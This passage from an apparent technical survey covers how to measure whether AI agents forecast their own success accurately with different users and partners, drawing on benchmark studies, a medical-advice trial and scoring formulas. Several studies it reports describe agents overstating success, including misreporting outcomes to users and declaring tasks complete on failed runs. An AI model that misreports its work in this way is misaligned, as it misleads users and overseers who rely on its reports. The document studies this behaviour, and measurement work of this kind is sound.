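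Developers can also vary the simulated user. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 tasks for web-browsing agents and had an LLM make each request in the words of four personas from a pool of 44. Agents running on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the personas' requests. The average was 50.4% for expert personas and 40.2% for older adults. Giving GPT-6 Astra the persona's full profile did not recover the loss.

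Unclear requests explain only some of the drop. In 59.9% of the runs that scored below the original request, the agent acted on what the user asked for but got it wrong. In 17.1%, the only requirements it missed were ones the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, for instance so the user could review a draft, and the scoring program counted this as a failure. The true drop is therefore somewhat smaller than the measured drop.

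An agent's success can depend on the user even when the request is the same. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tested this without live users, by giving phone agents the same requests on app screens filled with content to suit different user profiles. Six agents succeeded in 47.5% to 53.7% of tasks, with a difference of up to 9.3 percentage points between the best and worst profiles. They succeeded for every profile on only 16.7% to 25.8% of task types. Part of the drop from the overall success rate would occur even if the profiles were identical, because an agent that fails at random half the time will rarely succeed for every profile.

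### When the user thinks the task is done

Outside a test, the agent often has no scoring program and can only learn from what the user says about the result. Li and colleagues asked their simulated users to judge 800 failed tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending an email. The users considered 56% of them done when the agent reported back, and 27% after seeing what had changed on the website. In some of these tasks, the user had asked the agent to stop early, which the program scored as a failure. Among the other failures, when the agent scored lower with the persona than with the original instruction, users thought the task was done 55% of the time if the agent had misreported the outcome and 41% of the time if it had not.

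Partners who mistake failures for successes could keep an agent overconfident. Suppose partner B recognises every success but mistakes half of the agent's failures for successes. The agent succeeds in 40% of its tasks with B, but B reports success in 70%. An agent that learned from those reports would forecast 70%, and further reports from B would match that forecast.

People also disagree with the scoring program in τ-bench. Participants in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Known faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring may explain some of the disagreement. But an agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success needs to specify whether it means a correct database or a satisfied customer, since it can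 be calibrated for one and not the other.

### A randomised trial with medical advice

The largest drop in performance between testing a model alone and testing it with people comes from a medical study. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

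| Stage | How often a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. When the model did mention a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. On their own, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants using them did so under 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

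The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, whose scores were higher and less varied than people's and correlated only weakly with them. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted people's scores no better. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. Subtracting a constant from these test results would not have given a developer accurate forecasts, because the tests did not show which scenarios people would find hard.

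The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, so the measured size of the loss is probably out of date. But a developer can still compare the same three stages to find out whether information is lost on the way to the model or on the way back.

### How many people are enough

A small human sample can be worth more than any number of simulated conversations, because more simulation reduces random error but not the difference between the simulator and people. Suppose the true success rate with people is 63.6% and the simulated rate is 14.2 points too high, as with the most lenient simulator above. The standard error from n human conversations is

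√(0.636 × 0.364 / n),

which falls below 14.2 points at n = 12. If the simulator is 5 points off, people give the better estimate from 93 conversations, and if it is 2 points off, from about 580. These figures assume a different person in each conversation, randomly chosen tasks, and participants who resemble the eventual users.

*Lost in Simulation* estimated that four tasks would take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, 12 conversations take about two hours of participants' time and 93 take about 15. This is practical for most products, but not after every change to the agent. Comparing groups of users takes more conversations, about 300 with each group to reliably detect an 11-point difference like the one between the two dialect groups.

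The developer does not know how far off the simulator is until some people have done the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The developer can then use the average difference on the shared tasks to correct the estimate from the large simulated sample. If human and simulated results vary equally, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone only when the two sets of results have a correlation above 0.5. When the correlation is as weak as it was in the medical trial, the developer would do better to use the human results directly.

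Simulated tests are still useful for finding faults and for checking that a change has not broken anything. They are less suitable for forecasting how an agent will perform with real users. An agent that scores low with a simulated user may score even lower with real ones, as the hardest retail tasks showed.

### Users who change what they ask for

A good human sample can also go out of date, because people adapt to the agent. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines two email-writing models that each get a routine request from 100 users. Users who get an unusable draft leave, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult.

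| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second-round requests | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Usable drafts in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The better model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but its success rate falls further because its users give it harder requests. It would score higher on a fixed set of requests, while the older model would score higher in a live experiment that counted usable drafts. Li proves that more data does not remove this disagreement, since the two methods measure different things.

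If the better model forecast 90% because of its first-round results, it would be overconfident by about 18 points in the second round, even though its users and ability hadn't changed. Forecasting 90% for routine requests and 70% for difficult ones would keep it calibrated in both rounds. The developer therefore needs to record what kind of request each user makes as well as whether it succeeds, and to keep sampling after launch. Early samples can also include too few difficult requests, because people who learned from an older model not to make them may take a while to try again.

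## Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

To find out whether an agent expected its 40% success rate with partner B, a developer needs a forecast as well as the result. The simplest way to get one is to ask for a probability, either from the acting agent or from a fresh copy, which is a new session of the same model without the acting agent's history. A developer can also infer the forecast from a decision, such as whether the agent accepts a bet on its own success.

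| Choice | Useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the attempt | Deciding whether to take the task | The agent has seen little of the task or the partner |
| Ask during the attempt | Deciding whether to stop or get help | The question may change how the agent works |
| Ask after the attempt | Deciding whether to check or redo the work | The attempt has already used time and money |
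| Ask the acting agent | Using everything it saw, including the partner's replies | It may favour its own work |
| Ask a fresh copy | Controlling what the forecaster knows | It sees only what the developer provides |
| Ask for a probability | Measuring calibration | The agent may not act on the number |
| Infer it from a decision | Finding the forecast the agent acts on | Decisions also depend on the stakes and on attitudes to risk |

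### Four forecasts for the same coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates of success made before, during and after attempts at the same tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Fresh copies of each model estimated the chance that its attempt would succeed.

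The copies could read files but not run code. Before the attempt, they saw the task and the existing code. During it, they saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After it, they saw the finished change, or "patch". In a fourth version, they saw the patch and had instructions to look for bugs before giving a probability.

The table includes AUROC, a measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

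| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Mean forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
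| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of each success rate is at most 5 percentage points. The AUROCs are less certain, because Gemini had only 22 successes and the other models did not have many more. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All three models discriminated slightly better before the attempt than after, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

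Seeing the finished work could plausibly make forecasts worse, because a patch that looks sensible can distract from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecast chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option it could not look up. The forecast made after seeing the tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

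People seem to learn more than chatbots do from having done a task. In an experiment that Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people lowered their estimates of their own performance afterwards, but the chatbots did not. An older version of Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

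When the agents looked for bugs before forecasting, their mean forecasts fell by 12 to 15 points, and the cost per task about doubled. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the search found some real faults, though these differences could be due to chance.

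One such fault was in a failed patch for a library catalogue. The patch fetched a new field from the database, but another part of the code dropped the field before displaying it. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed the fault and gave it 25%.

A bug search would probably miss some failures the partner causes. If the partner gives the wrong travel date, the agent's booking can match the conversation perfectly and still be wrong. To catch this, a reviewer needs to know that the partner often gets dates wrong.

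### Forecasts with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments, using models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, they asked each model to predict whether it could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and warned that a failure would be very costly. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting. Every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models didn't improve with capability.

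The second experiment was the series of contracts from the first section, with a dollar to win or lose on each. To make half of them winnable, the researchers mixed tasks that all the original models had solved with tasks that all of them had failed. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that forecast perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, but no better at telling winnable contracts from the rest.

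To check whether the decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, *w*. In each group, they looked for the cut-off forecast that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions. At a cut-off p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

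where u(w) is the value the model places on having a profit of *w* dollars. A model that only wants to maximise its average profit has a cut-off of 50%. If the cut-off is 70%, losing a dollar is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as winning one is good. Every model turned out to be risk-averse in this sense, and every model's u rose with profit, as a rational agent's would.

An agent that decides rationally can still lose money if its forecast is inflated. Suppose the agent in the running example has a cut-off of 70% and forecasts 80% with both partners, so it accepts every contract. It earns an average of 60 cents per contract with A and loses an average of 20 cents with B. If it forecast 40% with B, it would decline those contracts under the same cut-off and lose nothing.

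The word "rational" may be too strong, for two reasons. Each model gave its forecast and then its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the forecast. The models also had instructions to decline contracts they were not confident about, which could explain some of their risk aversion.

### Inferring a forecast from a decision

If an agent gains *g* for success and loses *l* for failure, accepting is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above l/(g + l). An agent that will risk one dollar to win one, but won't risk four dollars to win one, therefore seems to put its chance of success between 50% and 80%. If it is risk-averse, its real forecast may be higher.

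The same reasoning applies to decisions about a partner. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, a model has three jobs. It can give each one to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always works. The partner has a 70% chance of being in a good state, in which it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that the partner's state for that kind of work is redrawn, with good and bad equally likely.

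On the last job, which is of the same kind as the first, failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5, so the partner is worth using if its chance of failure is below 3.5/12, or 29%. If the partner succeeded at the first job, the chance that it was in a good state rises to 87.5%. Allowing for a possible change of state since then lowers this to 72.5%, which gives a 26.5% chance of failing the last job. If the partner failed the first job, the same calculation gives a 49% chance of failure. A model that reasons correctly will use the partner in the first case and pay for the backup in the second. But these choices only show whether the model's estimate was above or below 29%, so an estimate of 5% would lead to the same choice as one of 28%.

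Decisions can also respond too little to probabilities. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested models that could pay to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they inspected by at most 21 points, while the severity of the problem and the cost of inspecting had strong effects. An evaluator who inferred the models' beliefs from their inspections could have concluded that the models had barely noticed the change in probability. It is safer to collect both the agent's probability estimate and its decision, preferably in separate sessions so that neither influences the other.

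An agent that declares a task complete is also implicitly predicting success, and that prediction is often wrong. In *EngiWorld* (2026), agents declared completion in 49% of 3,366 failed runs and declared failure in 5%.

### Asking while the work is under way

An agent gathers evidence about a new partner as they work together, so a forecast halfway through could be more useful than one at the start. Tests without partners give mixed evidence on whether agents can make good use of what they see.

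In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call, such as running a command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

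Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend, with forecasts of success falling during the attempt on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's mean forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But forecasts were almost as low in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, and the two averages stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more when it succeeded than when it failed.

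Claude's mean forecast must have crossed its true success rate of 27% between the halfway and three-quarter points. An evaluator who asked at that moment would have found no overall overconfidence, even though the forecasts were hardly better than guesses at telling successes from failures.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work how likely it was to succeed, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy that was reading the agent's work, using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Either difference could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, as could the different models and tasks.

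The kind of task matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions by searching the web, and collected a forecast at every step. Halfway through, the mean forecast was 77%, compared with a success rate of 31%, and the average AUROC was about 0.60. By the end, the mean forecast had fallen to 65% and the AUROC had risen to 0.85. The agents' early confidence was often about a line of search they later dropped for another.

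On command-line tasks, three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest this is because earlier commands change the files that later ones depend on, which makes a bad start harder to undo. If they are right, early forecasts with a new partner should be most informative when misunderstandings are hard to repair.

The final AUROCs on the command-line tasks were 0.79 to 0.87, far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that fresh copies reached on finished patches. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and models differ. But an agent that has run its own code has information that a copy reading the result lacks, and the same is likely true of an agent that has just spent twenty minutes talking to B.

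According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a forecast at a given step can be scored only on attempts that lasted that long, so later forecasts are scored on a smaller and different group of attempts. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by keeping the last forecast of each finished attempt in the later averages. Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same fraction of their length, but that fraction can't be known until an attempt ends. A developer who wants to use forecasts while an attempt is running should therefore score them at fixed points, such as after the partner's third message.

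Knowing that a task is hard is also different from knowing that an attempt is going badly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. After training on the outcomes of its own attempts, a small agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was harder. Partner shift requires this harder judgment, because the chance of success changes while the task stays the same.

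### The acting agent or a fresh copy

Models tend to report more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) inserted each possible answer to multiple-choice questions into a conversation, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across six open-weight models, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply than as part of the user's message. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

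The models were also better calibrated when the answer came from the user, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as user input before asking about it. This adds no expense and needs no retraining. However, their tests cover short answers to objective questions, and most of the answers presented as the model's own were not ones it would have picked. We don't know whether the bias is as large when an agent judges an hour of work with a partner.

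Using a fresh copy only partly removes this bias. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw patches from another session and still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. In a side test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own model's patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so some of the preference for them may have been deserved.

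A fresh copy probably loses little private knowledge of the model's abilities, because the model may not have much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), leading models predicted their own behaviour in text-based tests. Their predictions fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own, which suggests that they were relying on general knowledge of AI assistants. A copy does lack the acting agent's experience of the partner, but this is useful in an experiment because the developer can choose exactly how much of that experience to restore.

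Developers who can access a model's internal activations can instead use them to predict whether the agent will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), these predictions beat predictions from the probabilities of the agent's words in all nine combinations of model and task. Predictions from activations do not depend on the wording of a question, but they must be learned from examples of past successes and failures, and those examples come from familiar partners.

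### Measurements of newer models

The models in the two main studies are now about a year old or more, and the newer evidence is less uniform. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then estimate their score from 0 to 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86 on two runs that scored above 96.

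These are estimates of a score rather than probabilities of success, and they come from preliminary runs. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every new model is overconfident, and not to subtract a standard amount from its forecasts. *AgentTime* also includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it covers their estimates of their running time, not of the quality of their work.

On very hard problems, overconfidence can still be extreme. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that met the study's criteria, it gave itself a 61.7% chance on average but settled only 10.3%. Part of that gap probably arises because the model chose the problems itself, and a list chosen for high forecasts will include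 many problems where it overestimated its chances.

Its forecasts were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. An agent might similarly rank its partners correctly while overestimating its chances with all of them. A developer could then use the forecasts to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether B is good enough.

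### Adding the partner to the question

None of the forecasts above depends on a partner. The following design would measure whether an agent takes its partner into account, though no study seems to have used it in this form.

The developer takes one set of tasks and two or more partners and asks fresh copies of the agent for forecasts under three conditions:

1. The copy sees the task and learns that it will work with a partner, but nothing about which one.
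2. It also sees a short description of the partner, such as "gives brief answers and often corrects earlier details".
3. Instead of the description, it sees a sample of the partner's behaviour, such as three conversations from other tasks.

The agent then attempts every task with every partner, so that the developer can compare the forecasts with the results. Invented results for the running example might look like this:

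| | With A | With B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Forecast without partner information | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Forecast with a description | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Forecast after a sample of behaviour | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

The last column matters most. Given the description, this agent's forecasts capture a fifth of the true difference between partners. Given the sample, they capture three-fifths. If the sample had instead lowered both forecasts to 55%, the agent would be less overconfident with B, but only because it had become more cautious about every partner. Testing with B alone could not show whether the agent had learned to distinguish between partners or had just become more cautious.

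Without partner information, the agent's forecasts for A and B can differ only by random variation, because the questions are identical. The forecasts still show what the agent assumes about its partner. If A and B are equally likely, the best single forecast is 60%, so an agent that answers 80% is treating an unknown partner as if it were A.

Each condition needs a fresh copy of the agent, since one that has already said 80% may stick to it. Success must be defined the same way in every condition. A description of the same length containing only irrelevant details, such as the partner's favourite colour, is a useful control because any extra text may shift a forecast. Whoever writes the real descriptions should not know the partners' success rates.

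The sample should not reveal whether the earlier tasks succeeded, because the agent could then give the past success rate as its estimate without understanding the partner's behaviour. A track record is also useful, but it belongs in a separate fourth condition. Some agents may ignore even a track record, as GPT-4.1 ignored its own record of failed contracts.

After the forecast, the developer can ask the same copy how it expects the partner to behave. If the agent predicts that B will keep changing the request but still forecasts 80%, it has noticed the difference between the partners but failed to revise its forecast. If it expects B to act like A, it has failed to notice the difference. Asking about the partner first might prompt a revision that the agent would not have made unaided.

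Collecting the forecasts takes little work compared with measuring the true success rates. With 50 tasks per partner, the 40-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 9 points, and 200 tasks per partner would halve that error. Two partners are enough to detect an agent that ignores partner information, but estimating how well an agent uses such information in general takes many more, for the reasons given in the section on cross-play.

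Parts of this design already exist. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* gives models a partner's stated success rates and then its actual results, but measures whether the models rely on the partner. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) varies what two agents in a simulated home know about each other, including whether each sees the other's state or predicts its next action, and measures how well the team does. Adding one question about the chance of success before each attempt would turn either experiment into a test of self-assessment.

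## Scoring the forecasts partner by partner

Once the tasks are finished, a developer can compare the agent's forecasts with the outcomes. Researchers mostly use four scores for this: overconfidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Each score can hide a large error with one partner if the developer calculates it over all tasks at once.

### The four formulas

For each task, let f be the forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With n tasks,

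Overconfidence = Σ (f − y) / n.

A negative value means the agent is underconfident. Forecasts that are too high on some tasks and too low on others cancel out, so a value of zero doesn't mean the forecasts are right.

ECE removes some of this cancelling. The developer sorts the tasks into bins with similar forecasts, such as 70% to 80%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, f̄_b is their mean forecast and ȳ_b is their success rate. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, and the result changes with the number and width of the bins. An agent can also get a perfect ECE by forecasting its overall success rate for every task, which doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it.

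The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = Σ (f − y)² / n.

It is a "proper" score, meaning that an agent gets the best result on average by stating the true probability. ECE is not, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out. The drawback of the Brier score is that it combines different kinds of error in one number. A standard formula separates them:

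Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall success rate. Resolution is higher when tasks with different forecasts also have different success rates. Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the success rates, so lower values are better.

AUROC compares the forecast for a random success, f_s, with the forecast for a random failure, f_u:

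AUROC = P(f_s > f_u) + ½ × P(f_s = f_u).

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. An agent that forecasts 99% with partner A and 98% with partner B gets the same AUROC as one that forecasts 80% and 40%.

### A hundred tasks with each partner

Suppose the agent in the running example attempts 100 tasks with each partner and succeeds at 80 with A and 40 with B. The table shows the scores of three ways of forecasting these results.

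| Forecast | Tasks | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | With A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| | With B | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| | All | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | With A | −20 points | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| | With B | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| | All | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% with A, 40% with B | With A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
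| | With B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| | All | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

When the agent forecasts 80%, each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64. The average is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.16 with A and (40 × 0.04 + 60 × 0.64)/100 = 0.40 with B, or 0.28 overall.

An agent that always forecasts 60% has a perfect ECE over all tasks, although its forecast is off by 20 points with each partner. Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes this agent from the one that forecasts 80% and 40%. In the formula above, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three agents. Always forecasting 80% adds 0.04 to the score for poor reliability. Forecasting 80% and 40% subtracts 0.04 for resolution, because it separates tasks with different success rates.

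The AUROC of 0.71 comes entirely from distinguishing the partners. Two-thirds of the successes were with A and three-quarters of the failures were with B, so a random success has a higher forecast than a random failure half the time. The two forecasts are equal in another five-twelfths of pairs. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 1/2 + 5/24, or about 0.71. Within each partner the AUROC is still 0.5, because the agent gives every task with that partner the same forecast.

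The developer therefore needs to compute each score for every partner separately and for all tasks together. The separate scores reveal errors that cancel out when the tasks are combined, and the combined AUROC shows whether the agent can tell good partners from bad ones. The combined scores depend on how many tasks each partner contributed, so they describe deployment only if each partner accounts for the same share of tasks there.

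### Comparing scores between partners

A worse Brier score with B than with A does not prove that the forecasts are worse with B. In the table, a perfectly calibrated forecast scores 0.24 with B, while a forecast that is 20 points too low scores 0.20 with A. If the agent gives every task the same forecast q and succeeds at rate a, then

Brier score = (q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The second term is the score the agent would get by always forecasting its exact success rate with that partner. Subtracting it leaves only the forecasting error, which is 0 with A and 0.16 with B for the agent that always forecasts 80%. If forecasts vary between tasks, the difference can be negative, which means the agent's forecasts scored better than always forecasting its average success rate with that partner.

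*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons between models. Across 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy between two models had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in their raw ECE. One of the paper's remedies reweights successes and failures so that both models have the same success rate.

Reweighting outcomes to equalize success rates is useful for comparing two agents, but it would hide miscalibration with an unfamiliar partner. To raise the success rate with partner B from 40% to 80%, each success would have to count twice as much and each failure a third as much. An agent that always forecast 80% would then look perfectly calibrated with B, even though it had failed to predict the drop in success. A developer checking for partner shift therefore shouldn't reweight the outcomes.

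### Large errors behind small averages

In an experiment reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a Qwen2.5-32B agent answered 300 questions by looking up articles and forecast its success at every step. The ECE over all steps was 0.125. At the first step the forecasts were 17 points too low on average, and at the sixth they were 32 points too high, though few attempts lasted that long. When the researchers fitted a single correction to all steps, the ECE fell to 0.028, but the late forecasts stayed about as overconfident as before.

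A single correction fitted to A and B together would have the same fault. It would turn the agent that always forecasts 80% into one that always forecasts 60%.

A small average error can also include a large error for one agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that uses the first part of a coding agent's run to predict whether the agent will succeed. Cao trained the program on nine agents, applied it to a tenth, and repeated this for each of the ten. When the program predicted at least a 95% chance of success, its predictions were too high by an average of 2 percentage points across all the agents. For GPT-5-mini they were 19 points too high, because only 78% of those runs succeeded. After adjusting for each agent's overall success rate, the gap for GPT-5-mini was still 14 points.

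The 2-point average did not reveal the 19-point difference. Most of the other differences between agents were small, though, so this isn't evidence that such predictions usually fail with a new agent. Cao could not confirm the result on a second benchmark, where the program never assigned GPT-5-mini a high probability of success. The forecasts also came from an outside program, and the agents' own forecasts might have different errors.

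Averages over people can hide similar differences. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulation gap was 15.1 points for all US participants, but 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who allowed for a 15-point error for everyone would have been too cautious about the Standard American English speakers and would have underestimated the error for the African American Vernacular English speakers.

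### Why reweighting old results fails

A developer usually has many results with familiar partners and few with new ones. Adjusting the old results would avoid the need to collect more, but such adjustments can carry over badly to new conditions. In early work on image classifiers, Ovadia and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' confidence on ordinary images, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Calibration was good on ordinary images but became much worse as the distortion increased.

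The standard adjustment for a new mix of tasks is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old results on tasks that are more common in deployment. The estimated success rate is

Σ w(x) y / Σ w(x), where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Here x describes the task, and p_old and p_new are how often such tasks occur in testing and deployment. This works only if the chance of success on a given x stays the same, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. A new partner changes that chance without changing x.

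Suppose half the test tasks with A were easy and half were hard, and the agent succeeded on 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. In deployment, three-quarters of the tasks are hard and the partner is B, with whom both success rates are 40 percentage points lower. Importance weighting correctly lowers the estimate from 80% to 75% to account for the harder tasks, but the true success rate is 35%. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, all the weights would have been 1 and the estimate would have stayed at 80%.

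Including the partner's features in x can solve the problem, provided that they capture what affects success and that some test partners had them. For example, suppose 20 of 200 test tasks involved partners who changed their request midway, and 9 of those succeeded, compared with 151 of the other 180. If half the tasks in deployment involve such partners, the estimated success rate falls from 80% to 64%, and half the weight in that estimate comes from only 20 tasks. If no test partner had changed a request, p_old would be zero for such partners and the weight would be undefined, so reweighting could not help.

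Estimating success without any outcomes has a similar limit. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposed learning a confidence threshold from familiar data and estimating accuracy as the share of new cases above it. It also showed that no method can identify accuracy without outcomes unless it assumes something about how the data have changed. If the agent's forecasts have the same distribution with B as with A, the threshold method will predict the same success rate with both.

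Later work has not solved this problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that different models may even agree more while they are consistently wrong. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner. Calibration methods designed for changed data were not reliably better than simpler ones, and improving calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data. The running example has the same trade-off if the agent cannot tell its partners apart. Lowering every forecast from 80% to 60% improves the Brier score with B from 0.40 to 0.28 but worsens it with A from 0.16 to 0.20.

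### How many tasks each partner needs

Since old results can't replace new ones, the developer has to complete some tasks with B. The 95% interval around a success rate a extends about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) on either side:

| Tasks with the partner | Success rate of 40% | Success rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
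| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

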